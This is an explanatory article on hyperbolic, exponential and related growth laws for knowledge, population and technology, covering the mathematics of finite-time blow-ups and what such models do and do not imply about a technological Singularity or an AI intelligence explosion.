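# Hyperbolic and exponential models of the growth of knowledge and technology, and what they imply about a Singularity

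## Growth laws and the two meanings of "singularity"

Hyperbolic growth accelerates so strongly that its equation reaches infinity on a definite date. Exponential growth also accelerates, but it stays finite at every date. Since 1960 a number of physicists, economists and futurists have fitted hyperbolic curves to historical data on world population, economic output, lists of inventions and other proxies for the growth of knowledge. Some futurists have linked the date on which such a curve becomes infinite with a technological "Singularity", a supposed turning point after which history would no longer follow its earlier patterns. The link rests partly on mathematics and partly on the word "singularity", which has at least two meanings.

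### Stocks, growth rates and doubling times

A stock, written x, is any quantity that accumulates, such as people, books or computing power. Its relative growth rate is the increase per year divided by the current stock, so a library that holds 100,000 books and gains 7,000 a year is growing at 7 per cent. At a steady 7 per cent a year, the doubling time is about ten years. A growth law relates the rate of increase, dx/dt, to the size of the stock. The quickest way to tell one law from another is to see how the doubling time changes as the stock grows. In the table below, the first doubling always takes ten years.

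| Growth law | Rate of increase | First five doubling times, in years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | constant | 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 |
| Logistic (ceiling at 20 times the starting stock) | proportional to x times the room left below the ceiling | 10, 10.9, 13.1, 24, never |
| Exponential | proportional to x | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 |
| Double-exponential (starting from 2 units) | proportional to x log x | 10, 5.8, 4.2, 3.2, 2.6 |
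| Hyperbolic | proportional to x² | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25, 0.625 |

Under linear growth, a quantity increases by the same amount every year, as when an archive takes in a fixed quota of files, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Exponential growth needs feedback, meaning that the quantity contributes to its own increase. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026), a paper on AI systems that help to build better AI systems, gives the example of an animal population that grows in proportion to its size. The equation is dx/dt = kx, where x is the size of the population and k is the relative growth rate. Because k is constant, the doubling time is too.

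Logistic growth is almost exponential at first, then slows as it approaches a ceiling, forming an S-shaped curve. If the ceiling is 20 times the starting stock, a stock that has grown to 16 times its starting size can never double again. Sandberg's survey *An overview of models of technological singularity* explains how knowledge might grow this way. If the universe contains only a finite number of useful facts, every discovery leaves fewer to find, and the remaining ones get harder to find.

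In double-exponential growth, the logarithm of the stock grows exponentially. The doubling times shrink for ever, but slowly. In the example above, the stock doubles three times in the first 20 years, a thousand times in about a century, and a million times in about two centuries. The stock becomes extremely large, but it is finite on every date.

Hyperbolic growth comes from the equation dx/dt = kx², the quadratic law. Divide both sides by x and the relative growth rate turns out to be kx, so a stock twice as large grows at twice the percentage. Each doubling then takes half as long as the last, and 10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 and so on never adds up to more than 20. All the doublings there could ever be fit into 20 years. (The solution is x = C/(t* − t), where C is a constant and t* is the blow-up date, here year 20.)

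Exponential and hyperbolic curves look much alike on an ordinary graph. A logarithmic scale separates them, because it turns the exponential into a straight line while the hyperbola still bends upwards. *The Socio-technological Singularity*, an essay by Francis Heylighen on Principia Cybernetica Web, gives a more direct test, which is to plot 1 divided by the stock. Hyperbolic growth then becomes a straight line that slopes downwards and reaches zero on the blow-up date.

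Growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite on some date, as double-exponential growth shows. Ord complains that recent models of AI progress conflate faster-than-exponential growth with growth that becomes infinite. Their equations only allow x to increase at a rate given by a power of x, and under those equations any growth faster than exponential does become infinite in finite time. So evidence that a percentage growth rate has been rising, even for a very long time, is not yet evidence for the quadratic law.

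### Three things called "quadratic"

The word "quadratic" causes trouble here, because writers on growth attach it to three different curves.

In the quadratic law, dx/dt = kx², the yearly increase is proportional to the square of the stock, so doubling the stock quadruples the increase. This law produces simple hyperbolic growth, and most claims about a blow-up concern it.

In ordinary mathematical usage, "quadratic growth" means that a stock grows as the square of time, which is slower than exponential growth. If the first doubling takes 10 years, the next four take about 14, 20, 28 and 40. Ord uses the phrase this way, for growth in which the rate of increase is proportional to the square root of the stock. "Quadratic" can therefore describe both a curve that eventually falls below every exponential and an equation whose solution overtakes every exponential within a finite time.

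"Quadratic-hyperbolic" growth follows the curve C/(t* − t)², with the square in the denominator. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (Korotayev and Malkov, 2012) fits this curve to world economic output from the year 1 to 1973, and the simple hyperbola C/(t* − t) to world population over the same period. Quadratic-hyperbolic growth also reaches infinity on a definite date. Despite its name, it does not obey the quadratic law, because its feedback is weaker, with a rate of increase proportional to the 1.5 power of the stock. If the first doubling takes 10 years, the next ones take about 7.1, 5, 3.5 and 2.5 years, and the full series adds up to about 34 years, compared with 20 for the simple hyperbola.

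### An infinity in an equation, a turning point in history

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops being well behaved, here because its value becomes infinite. Futurists borrowed this term for a property of an equation and used it to name a supposed event in history, the Singularity with a capital S, often with what Ord describes as "an almost mystical undertone". The two meanings have been mixed up ever since.

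Hardly anyone who works with these equations expects anything to actually become infinite, and Ord is unsure whether a single person in the field does. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues calculated in 1960 that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, but they gave the date, as Korotayev and Malkov put it, tongue-in-cheek. The infinity is usually interpreted the way physicists interpret singularities. Sandberg points out that Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity both contain singularities, and that physicists treat them as marking where the theory stops applying. On this interpretation, if a growth equation has been right so far, it must stop holding before the blow-up date, t*. The equation doesn't specify why, and growth could reach a ceiling, collapse, or quietly become exponential again.

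The historical sense has a short paper trail. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, writing an obituary of John von Neumann, recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology. As Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, remembered it, this progress seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Later authors often credit the phrase to von Neumann, though Ulam's sentence does not make clear which of the two men came up with it. It contains no equation and no date. (In complex analysis an "essential singularity" is a different and wilder thing than the infinity of a hyperbola, so the phrase is poor evidence that either man had hyperbolic growth in mind.)

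The feedback loop came from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The argument gives a reason for growth to feed on itself. Whether the result is exponential, double-exponential or hyperbolic depends on how much each round of design adds and how long it takes, which the argument does not settle.

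Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, linked the word "singularity" to intelligent machines. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reproduces his account of first using "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, and his January 1983 magazine piece, which compares the coming transition to the centre of a black hole. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) defined the event as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He took von Neumann to mean normal technological progress, whereas he considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity.

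Vinge's Singularity is a limit on what people can foresee. His 1993 essay mentions "an exponential runaway" but, as Sandberg notes, contains no quantitative model. Others added the idea of infinite growth. The essay on Principia Cybernetica Web attributes to Vinge the view that the doubling time of knowledge would fall to zero, so that an infinite amount of knowledge would appear in a finite time. A few paragraphs later, it cautions against taking such models too literally.

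By the time Sandberg surveyed the literature he could list nine meanings of "technological singularity":

- accelerating change, meaning exponential or faster growth of technology
- self-improving technology, where better tools speed up the making of better tools
- an intelligence explosion in Good's sense
- the emergence of superintelligence
- a prediction horizon, beyond which humans cannot foresee events
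- a phase transition to a new form of organisation, for example from human to posthuman society
- a complexity disaster, where growing interconnection raises both the payoffs and the instability until a crisis comes
- an inflexion point, where a logistic curve stops speeding up and starts to slow down
- infinite progress, where the rate of progress in some domain becomes infinite in finite time

Only infinite progress requires anything to become infinite, and Sandberg adds that few people, if any, find it plausible. His one possible exception is the physicist Frank Tipler, whose Omega Point theory puts infinite information at the final moment of a collapsing universe. The inflexion point assumes that growth has a ceiling. Accelerating change, which relies most on fitted curves, does not require hyperbolic growth either. Yudkowsky (2007) divides Singularity talk into three schools and describes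 the strong form of the accelerating change school's claim as smooth technological curves that are "typically exponential".

A good hyperbolic fit to the past does not show that superhuman machines are coming. Infinite knowledge is impossible, but that does not refute Good or Vinge. Sandberg thinks the word "singularity" has misled critics into dismissing the whole subject as unphysical.

### What to count as knowledge

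The quadratic law describes the growth of a quantity, but knowledge has no natural numerical measure, so researchers use substitutes. The oldest is population, chosen because more people means more potential inventors. Another is economic output, which measures what people can do with what they know. Other researchers use the number of inventions, scientific publications, stored bits, or historical turning points such as the origin of writing, or the speed of computers. Work on AI faces the same difficulty. Ord calls the problem of measuring intelligence "extremely thorny" and observes that recent models avoid it by tracking how efficiently AI systems use their computing power. In his view, such models describe an explosion of efficiency or labour, and the explosion of intelligence has yet to be modelled.

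The choice among these measures matters because they don't all rise and fall together. The growth law of science, for example, depends on which findings are counted. Sandberg cites a rule, named after the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, that the total number of first-rate scientific findings grows only as the logarithm of investment in science. If investment grows exponentially, first-rate findings accumulate linearly, while second-rate findings may grow exponentially.

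A model by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which Sandberg also describes, is a clearer example. Moravec assumed that computer speed rises exponentially with "world knowledge", so each further unit of knowledge multiplies the speed by the same factor. If a fixed number of humans add knowledge at a constant rate, knowledge grows linearly while computer speed grows exponentially, which is the familiar pattern of Moore's law. If the computers themselves produce the knowledge, at a rate proportional to their speed, then computer speed obeys the quadratic law exactly. Knowledge is the logarithm of that speed, so it grows far more slowly, but it also becomes infinite on the same date.

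A growth law depends on what is measured, so changing the measure can change the law. For example, the square of a hyperbolic quantity is quadratic-hyperbolic, and the exponential of a linear quantity is exponential. The choice of measure can also determine whether a blow-up is physically possible. The number of bits stored in a finite region cannot go to infinity, because physics limits it. Sandberg puts the limit for a one-kilogram, one-metre system at around 10⁴³ bits. No comparable limit is known for the value of what those bits contain, if anyone could measure it.

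There is no neutral way to choose among these counts. A publication count gives a trivial paper the same weight as a great one. A list of great inventions avoids that problem, but whoever compiles it may favor recent events, which are better documented and more vivid. Heylighen accepted in his essay on Principia Cybernetica Web that an analyst may find different dates for infinity, or none, depending on the variable and the range of data.

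"Knowledge grows hyperbolically" is therefore several claims, about people, output, inventions, publications, bits and computing speed. Each needs its own test of whether the relative growth rate has risen in proportion to the stock, and over what period. Even if a measure has grown this way in the past, it may not continue to do so. World population fitted the quadratic law well for many centuries but stopped fitting it from about 1970.

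## The mathematics: when a growth equation reaches infinity in finite time

### Solving the quadratic law

The quadratic law, dx/dt = kx², takes only a few lines to solve. First collect everything about the stock on one side and everything about time on the other:

dx/x² = k dt

Then add up both sides from the start, when the stock is x₀, to time t. The left side comes to 1/x₀ − 1/x and the right side to kt, so

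1/x = 1/x₀ − kt

(This is why a plot of 1 divided by the stock is a falling straight line.) Turning both sides upside down gives the solution:

x = x₀/(1 − kx₀t)

The denominator starts at 1 and falls steadily to zero at t = 1/(kx₀). The stock passes every finite value before then.

Under the quadratic law, the relative growth rate is kx, so the time from the start to blow-up, 1/(kx₀), equals 1 divided by the initial relative growth rate. Any moment can be treated as the start, so the time left always equals 1 divided by the current relative growth rate. A stock growing at 1 per cent a year has 100 years left, and one growing at 5 per cent has 20. The result does not depend on the stock's units, which is useful for something like knowledge that has no natural unit. The formula also provides a quick check on a claimed blow-up date.

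Take a stock that is growing at 2 per cent a year now. The quadratic law puts the blow-up 50 years away. The table compares it with a stock that keeps growing at 2 per cent, with both starting at 1. (The percentages are rates at an instant, so 100 per cent, held for a whole year, would multiply the stock by 2.72.)

| Year | Stock under the quadratic law | Its growth rate | Stock under exponential growth |
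|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2% | 1 |
| 25 | 2 | 4% | 1.65 |
| 37.5 | 4 | 8% | 2.12 |
| 43.75 | 8 | 16% | 2.40 |
| 49 | 50 | 100% | 2.66 |
| 49.9 | 500 | 1,000% | 2.71 |
| 50 | infinite | infinite | 2.72 |

The doublings take 25, 12.5 and 6.25 years, and so on. The first takes half of the whole period, and when it ends the exponential stock isn't far behind. Almost all the growth happens in the last year.

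The same solution implies a long period of slow growth in the past. The stock was half its present size 50 years ago, a quarter 150 years ago and an eighth 350 years ago. With steady growth at 2 per cent, it would have been an eighth of its present size only 104 years ago.

### Any feedback exponent above 1

Squaring is more than a blow-up requires. Let the rate of increase be kx^(1+e), where e is the amount by which the feedback exponent exceeds 1. (It is just a small number here, not the constant 2.718.) The same steps as before give

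x = x₀/(1 − e g₀ t)^(1/e)

where g₀ is the initial relative growth rate. The denominator reaches zero at t* = 1/(e g₀). With e = 1 this is the quadratic law again. Halving e doubles the wait, and the wait is finite for every e above zero. All the stocks in the next table start at 1 and grow at 2 per cent a year at first.

| Feedback exponent | Blow-up after | First doubling takes | Each later doubling, compared with the one before | Stock after 40 years |
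|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 years | 25 years | 50% as long | 5.00 |
| 1.5 | 100 years | 29.3 years | 71% as long | 2.78 |
| 1.1 | 500 years | 33.5 years | 93% as long | 2.30 |
| 1 | never | 34.7 years | equally long | 2.23 |

The row for 1.5 is the quadratic-hyperbolic curve that Korotayev and Malkov fitted to world economic output. The last two rows are hard to tell apart with real data. After 40 years the two stocks differ by about 3 per cent, less than the error in most historical series, yet only one reaches infinity in finite time. The blow-up date is very sensitive to e when e is small. At 2 per cent growth, an exponent of 1.2 puts it 250 years away and an exponent of 1.02 puts it 2,500 years away.

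*SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) uses the same family in different notation. This page of notes replaced the equations in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999), where computers create the knowledge that speeds them up. Moravec wrote the exponent as (n + 1)/n, started the stock at 1 and obtained the solution (n/(n − t))^n, which becomes infinite at t = n. This is the formula above with e = 1/n and an initial growth rate of 1. As n grows, the exponent gets closer to 1 and the blow-up comes later, but it "never actually goes away" for any finite n. The solution becomes an ordinary exponential only in the limit. Moravec said he was surprised to get a singularity merely by setting the exponent to 2.

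So an exponent of 2 is sufficient for a blow-up but not necessary. If knowledge feeds back on itself less strongly than the quadratic law assumes, the infinity comes later, and it disappears only if the exponent is 1 or less.

### The exact condition

Powers of x are a convenient choice, and there is no reason why the world should stick to them. Suppose the rate of increase is some other function of the stock, f(x). When the stock is x, climbing a further small step dx takes a time of dx/f(x). Adding up the times of all the steps from x₀ to infinity gives the blow-up date:

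t* = ∫ dx/f(x), from x₀ to ∞

The stock reaches infinity on that date if the sum is finite, and never does if the sum grows without limit. Ord calls this the blow-up condition, and adds that f(x) must stay above zero at every stock from x₀ upwards, because growth would stop at any stock where f(x) was zero.

The condition is easier to see by adding up the time each doubling takes. The total is finite under the quadratic law and infinite under exponential growth. The law f(x) = x log x falls between the two. Its tenth doubling takes roughly a tenth as long as the first, and its hundredth roughly a hundredth as long, so the total time behaves like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, which grows without limit even though the terms shrink toward zero. The growth therefore never reaches infinity in finite time, but it is super-exponential because the relative growth rate, log x, keeps rising without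 limit. This is the double-exponential growth in the earlier table of growth laws.

Growth of this kind never reaches infinity in finite time, but it can stay ahead of growth that does for almost the entire period before the blow-up. Moravec solved a closely related equation, dx/dt = x(1 + log x), and got exp(exp(t) − 1), where exp is the exponential function. This solution, scaled to an initial growth rate of 2 per cent, can be compared with the stock whose feedback exponent is 1.1, which becomes infinite in year 500. By year 400, the stock with exponent 1.1 has grown to just under ten million times its starting size, while the double-exponential stock has grown by a factor with 1,295 digits. The double-exponential stock keeps its lead until a tiny fraction of a second before the end of year 500, when the other stock overtakes it and becomes infinite.

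A small change to the equation can determine whether growth reaches infinity in finite time. Squaring the logarithmic factor in Moravec's equation, to get x(1 + log x)², brings the blow-up back. Multiplying by another logarithm instead, as in x log x log log x, gives a triple exponential, which is finite at every date, and one more logarithm gives a quadruple exponential. In each case, raising the last factor to any power above 1 restores the blow-up. Moravec called this "tickling the tail of the singularity" and wondered what the limit of the whole series might be.

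Not every curve that reaches infinity in finite time is a hyperbola. Ord points out that if a stock x increases at a rate of x(log x)², it climbs faster than any hyperbola, but its growth is more spread out over time. If the rate is exp(x), the stock lags behind every hyperbola and catches up only at the last instant.

Ord concedes that the zone between exponential growth and blow-up is narrow, and that something as ordinary as ideas getting harder to find could push growth out of it. Economists call an exponent of exactly 1 a knife-edge case, and x log x, which lies in this zone, looks like an even more special one. Ord replies that it looks that way only to someone who has already assumed a power law, since the two factors could come from different places. If x is the number of researchers, and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of how many colleagues there are, the total is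 x log x. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil had made the same argument in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec, which Sandberg quotes. He reasoned that doubling the number of internet users doubles the number of people served but adds only a little to what each of them gets out of it. Although Kurzweil is the writer most closely associated with the word "Singularity", he did not believe in a mathematical one, and he preferred this form partly because it avoids infinite information.

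The sum in this condition runs over all stocks up to infinity, but every dataset stops somewhere, so data alone cannot show whether the condition holds. If a rate of increase followed x² exactly up to a trillion units and was proportional to x from there on, there would be no blow-up, but nobody could tell this from measurements below a trillion. Ord's example is a measure of AI capability that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If the pattern continued for ever, the measure would grow as exp(0.05t²), with t in months, which is faster than any exponential but finite at every date.

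### Growth in rounds

Everything so far assumes that each addition to the stock contributes as soon as it exists, but real feedback takes time. When a microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, and the howl builds up in steps of that length. These steps are too short to notice, so a continuous equation describes them well enough. Designing a new computer chip takes far longer. Ord's main argument, published in August 2026, is that these delays determine whether a blow-up is possible at all.

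If the quadratic law works in separate rounds, each adding the square of the current stock, a stock of 1 grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. The number of digits roughly doubles each round, so the growth is double-exponential. If every round lasts one year, the stock is finite on any date, because only a finite number of rounds fit in before then and each adds a finite amount. This holds even with stronger feedback. If each round adds exp(x), where x is the current stock, the stock becomes a tower of exponentials that gains a level every year but remains finite. A continuous equation with a fixed delay, where today's increase depends on the stock some set time ago, can't reach infinity in finite time either.

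Suppose the stock in the 2 per cent example grows by the quadratic law in yearly rounds, adding 2 per cent of its square each year. In year 25 it is 1.95, against 2 for the continuous version, and in year 40 it is 4.4 against 5. In year 50, when the continuous stock is infinite, the stock that grows in rounds is about 18. It reaches about 575 in year 55 and around 10³⁶ in year 60. The delay removes the infinity, but growth is still explosive.

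A loop can reach infinity by some date only if it completes infinitely many rounds before then. The generation time, which is the length of one round, must therefore shrink towards zero, and the lengths of all the rounds must also add up to a finite total. They do if each round is half as long as the one before. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total length grows without limit. About 12,000 of them fit into the first ten years and about 272 million into the first twenty, but the number completed by any date is always finite. If the nth round instead lasts 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, infinitely many rounds fit into about 101 years.

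Ord turns this into a theorem. Growth in rounds blows up if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total. Ord names this the Zeno condition, since it allows infinitely many steps in a finite time.
- The stock would eventually pass every finite level if the rounds went on for ever. This is the boundlessness condition.

For the stock to reach infinity in finite time, its increases must add up to infinity and the lengths of the rounds must add up to a finite total. Both conditions are necessary, however easily one of them is met. Suppose each round multiplies the stock by 2 to the power of its own size, but the nth round lasts 1/n. There is no blow-up, because the lengths of the rounds add up to infinity. If the nth round instead adds only 1/n to the stock but lasts 1/n^1.01, the stock does blow up, because the increases still add up to infinity and the total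 time is finite.

The theorem distinguishes doubling time from generation time, which discussions of the Singularity tend to confuse. In the sequence 2, 6, 42, 1,806, with one round a year, the doubling time falls towards zero, averaging about ten weeks over the year in which the stock grows from 42 to 1,806. The generation time stays at a year. So when growth comes in rounds, the doubling time can fall towards zero without the stock reaching infinity in finite time.

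Some models do pass the test. In the scheme that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985, faster computers shorten the wait for the next, still faster ones, so the generation time keeps halving. But Ord thinks it "highly unlikely" that any real generation time can get arbitrarily close to zero, and concludes that super-exponential growth without a blow-up is the default case. The mathematics seems hard to dispute, but how much it matters is less clear, because hardly anyone expected a literal infinity. The theorem does imply that the shortest possible round of a feedback loop is at least as important as the exponent, which gets most of the attention.

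### Ceilings

Even where an equation permits a blow-up, something may limit the stock or how fast it can grow. Modelers usually represent a ceiling by subtracting a damping term from the rate of increase. This term is negligible at first and equals the growth term when the stock reaches the ceiling. For exponential growth, subtracting such a term produces the logistic curve. Ord suggests doing the same for faster-than-exponential growth.

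In a damped version of the 2 per cent example, the rate of increase is kx²(1 − x/K), and the ceiling K is 1,000 times the starting stock. Without the ceiling, the stock would reach 10 in year 45, and the ceiling delays this by only about six weeks. The stock reaches half the ceiling early in year 51 and 99 per cent of it a few months later. The ceiling has almost no effect for the first 45 years, so nobody could have worked out its height from the data for those years. Growth then goes from its most rapid to practically nothing within months, very close to the date on which the undamped equation becomes infinite.

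A minimum generation time limits how quickly rounds of growth can follow one another. Suppose a loop doubles the stock in every round, and the rounds last 10 years, 5 years, 2.5 years and so on, until they reach a floor of one month. The stock reaches 128 times its starting size after seven rounds, which take just under 20 years. From then on it doubles every month, so growth is exponential, and two years later the stock is about two billion times its starting size. If each round added only a fixed amount, growth at the floor would be linear.

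Ord considers a floor of this kind particularly likely for AI research. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades, and improving a model's main training run takes months. Rewriting the software around a finished model can take seconds, but Ord expects the gains from that alone to run out quickly. He finds a history with four phases plausible: exponential growth at human speed, super-exponential growth while the rounds get shorter, much faster exponential growth at machine speed, and finally a plateau. A hyperbola could fit the second phase well but would stop fitting soon after it.

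Physics sets harder limits. The Bekenstein bound caps the information in a region at an amount proportional to its radius times its energy, which gives Sandberg's figure of about 10⁴³ bits for a system of one kilogram and one metre. Spreading into space raises the cap, but only slowly. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume reachable after time t is at most 4πc³t³/3, where c is the speed of light. Growth that depends on resources in space can therefore eventually be no faster than the cube of time. Any exponential growth eventually exceeds that, so the limit rules out everlasting exponential growth as well as blow-ups. Sandberg notes that it is less obvious that knowledge, culture or "pure value" depends so strongly on resources.

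These ceilings are so high that we can learn little from them about when growth would stop. If a stock starts out growing at 2 per cent a year and its ceiling is 10²⁰ times its initial size, exponential growth takes about 2,300 years to reach the ceiling. Under the quadratic law, the stock reaches it in year 50, some 16 trillionths of a second before the blow-up date. No research team, factory or computer could complete a useful round of work that quickly, so growth would have fallen below the quadratic law long before storage ran out.

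### The case against infinite knowledge

Some economists go further and reject any equation that predicts infinite knowledge as wrong, because infinite knowledge is impossible. Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen make this argument precise with two tests in *On the Long-Run Evolution of Technological Knowledge* (2005). The first is that knowledge must not become infinite in finite time, a requirement they take from the growth theorist Robert Solow. If knowledge is an essential ingredient of production, infinite knowledge would mean infinite income per person on a particular day. The second is that knowledge must approach zero in the infinitely distant past without reaching it at any finite date.

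Only a power law with an exponent of exactly 1, which is ordinary exponential growth, passes both tests. An exponent above 1 fails the first because knowledge becomes infinite at the date 1/(e g₀) worked out above. An exponent below 1 passes the first but fails the second. For instance, with an exponent of 0.5 and growth of 2 per cent today, the equation implies that knowledge was exactly zero 100 years ago and then grew from nothing.

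Sandberg summarises this roughly as a proof that knowledge must grow exponentially, but Hakenes and Irmen call the surviving case "non-generic", meaning that the exponent would have to hit one exact value out of a continuous range. Solow (1994), in *Perspectives on Growth Theory*, had similarly called constant returns to capital a "very nonrobust assumption". The exponential case also no longer gives a plausible history once Hakenes and Irmen add a steadily growing population of researchers, because knowledge then stays above a fixed positive level however far back one goes, even as the population shrinks towards zero. A plausible history now requires an exponent below 1 and one exact starting level of knowledge. They conclude that equations that behave well in the future tend to behave badly in the past, and that finding the right one "may not be an easy task".

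One remedy they suggest is to replace continuous time with rounds of fixed length. If each round adds a multiple of some positive power of the stock of knowledge, the stock is finite at every future date, and going back in time it shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. The quadratic law with yearly rounds passes both tests, as does a law with any other positive exponent. The tests therefore single out exponent 1 only if we assume that feedback is instantaneous.

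Sandberg objects to the demand that a highly simplified model of a complicated process hold for all time. A model with a blow-up may describe present and near-future growth accurately, then stop applying when factors it omits become important. He adds that modelers often seem to choose their equations to avoid explosive growth, which makes the absence of explosions in their published results uninformative. Ord argues similarly, and observes that a hyperbola that fits for only a short time may still cover an enormous range of values of the stock.

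I think most modellers would agree with Sandberg, because the first test is oddly lenient towards exponentials. A single bit growing at 2 per cent a year would pass the Bekenstein limit for a one-kilogram, one-metre system in about 5,000 years. Exponential growth therefore also becomes impossible eventually, but economists still use it over periods where it works. Some measures can even reach infinity harmlessly, as the average time between a machine's errors does when the machine stops making any. But a model that holds only for a limited period can't tell us what happens at the blow-up date, t*, because it no longer applies by then. Sandberg's reply therefore supports using the hyperbola to describe the past, but not the claim that it holds right up to t*.

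### The blow-up date as a change of regime

Several writers have still tried to learn something from t*. The physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, whom Sandberg quotes, grant that singularities are idealisations that never occur in reality, but hold that they "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". They compare singularities to phase transitions, where a theoretical quantity diverges at a critical point and the real material changes state.

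The damped example above gives this reading some support. The undamped equation's blow-up date fell within months of when growth slowed, because the quadratic law held until the stock came near its ceiling and the ceiling was high. With other limits, the change can come much earlier. World population stopped following its hyperbola around 1970, more than half a century before the blow-up date of November 2026. So t* is at most the latest date by which the equation must fail, and it gives no information about what follows.

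In a 2007 model of cities by Luís Bettencourt and colleagues, which Sandberg describes, the growth regime can change more than once. A city's output rises more than proportionally with its size, while the cost of maintaining the city rises only in proportion. The equation has a blow-up, but Bettencourt and colleagues argue that the city would run short of resources first and begin to collapse. A major innovation can prevent this by lifting the resource limit, and the city then starts on a new curve with a later blow-up date. But bigger cities go through the cycle faster. With a feedback exponent of 1.5, a city that begins a cycle four times as large has half as long until the next crisis. The innovations therefore have to come at ever shorter intervals, and because these intervals add up to a finite total, the sequence of innovations has a blow-up date too.

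## Theoretical models: why knowledge might speed up its own growth

Even exponential growth of knowledge needs an explanation. If each generation passes on everything it knows and adds the same number of new ideas, knowledge grows only linearly. In *Why does human culture increase exponentially?*, Enquist, Ghirlanda and colleagues (2008) modelled how people create culture and pass it on. They concluded that transmission alone cannot produce exponential growth, and that existing culture must also make people more creative. Growth is exponential if doubling the amount of culture doubles the rate at which people add to it, whereas the quadratic law requires that rate to quadruple. Theorists have tried to explain the extra factor of two by growing populations, faster computers and the number of ways to combine existing inventions.

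### More people, more inventions

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, identified population as the extra factor. Technology is "nonrival", which means any number of people can use the same idea at once, so a better plough design serves a thousand farms as well as it serves ten. If everyone has the same small chance of making a useful discovery, a population twice as large improves its technology twice as fast. Kremer completes the loop with Thomas Malthus's idea that better technology produces more food, and the population then grows until income per person falls back to subsistence level.

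Sandberg gives the equations. With a fixed amount of land, output is

Y = (AL)^(1−s)

where A is the level of technology, L is the population, and s, a number between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the shortage of land holds output back. Income per person is therefore A^(1−s)/L^s. If it is stuck at subsistence level, L^s has to rise in step with A^(1−s), so the relative growth rate of population is (1−s)/s times that of technology. Kremer assumes that technology's relative growth rate is proportional to population, or bL. Putting the two together gives

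dL/dt = kL², with k = b(1−s)/s

Population follows the quadratic law for any value of s. Technology has a feedback exponent of 1/s, so it follows the quadratic law only if s is 1/2. Both reach infinity on the same date.

Korotayev's version, which Sandberg also reproduces, lets the population lag behind its food supply:

dN/dt = a(bT − N)N

dT/dt = cNT

Here N is population and T is technology. The first equation is a logistic curve whose ceiling, bT, rises as technology improves. The second is Kremer's assumption again. Whatever the starting point, the ceiling settles at a fixed percentage above the population, which is 10 per cent if c/a = 0.1. T is then proportional to N, and the two equations reduce to dN/dt = cN².

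Both versions assume that better technology leads to a larger population. For most of history this was roughly true. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) describes thousands of years in which technology and population grew while the average standard of living hardly rose, after which consumption per person rose dramatically within two centuries. The derivation of the square law fails once families use better technology to become richer instead of having more children.

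The loop could keep going if richer people invent more. Collins's *More people, more ideas* describes one of Kremer's variants, in which research productivity rises with income. According to Sandberg, Heylighen thinks the slowdown in population growth since the 1970s is still compatible with Korotayev's model, because parents now have fewer children and invest more in each, and the technology factor in cNT matters more than the number of people. This would keep technology accelerating only if the gain in skills made up for fewer births, and neither equation implies that it would.

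In Rein Taagepera's 1979 model, also covered in Sandberg's survey, a larger population speeds up technology only up to a certain size. The model also includes resources that can run out. Population grows hyperbolically at first, but if resources run short, it levels off and probably declines. If the population becomes large while resources are still plentiful, its growth becomes double-exponential. The model never produces infinite values, though it can switch from one kind of growth to another very quickly.

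### The cost of learning what is already known

A larger population contains more potential inventors, but each of them has to learn a good deal before adding anything new. Mesoudi (2011), in *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, worked out what happens if learning takes more and more effort as knowledge accumulates. The starting point was a model by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, in which everyone copies the most skilled member of the previous generation. Most copies are worse than the original, but a lucky few are better. The average skill, z, changes in each generation by

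Δz = −m + v(0.577 + ln N)

where m is the typical loss in copying, v measures how much the copies vary, and N is the population. If N is large enough, skill rises by the same amount in every generation for ever. Mesoudi made the loss proportional to the skill already accumulated, replacing m with mz, because complicated skills are harder to copy. Growth then stops at

z = (v/m)(0.577 + ln N)

In Mesoudi's example, a population of 100 reaches a ceiling of about 1.3. A population a million times larger would raise it only to about 4.7, because the ceiling depends on the logarithm of population size. In Kremer's model, the same increase in population would make technology grow a million times faster.

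Mesoudi's second model follows individual learners, each with 1,000 units of effort for a lifetime. Learning an existing idea takes 5 units and each attempt at a new one takes 10, and learners must learn the ideas in order. Once there are about 198 ideas, learning them takes 990 units and leaves enough for only one attempt at something new. Progress stops soon afterwards. When learners can pick the best available version of each idea, a population of 100 gets about as far as a much larger one, because adding people does not increase the effort each person has available.

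There is some evidence that learning existing knowledge has been taking more time and effort. Mesoudi points out that British mathematics students, even at master's level, learn no mathematics discovered after about 1900. He also cites an analysis of 294 scientists and inventors by the economist Benjamin Jones, which found that the age at which they were most likely to make a major contribution rose from about 32 in 1900 to about 38 in 2000. Jones attributes the change to longer training. But six years is far less than a lifetime, so this is much better evidence that longer learning slows progress than that it will soon stop it.

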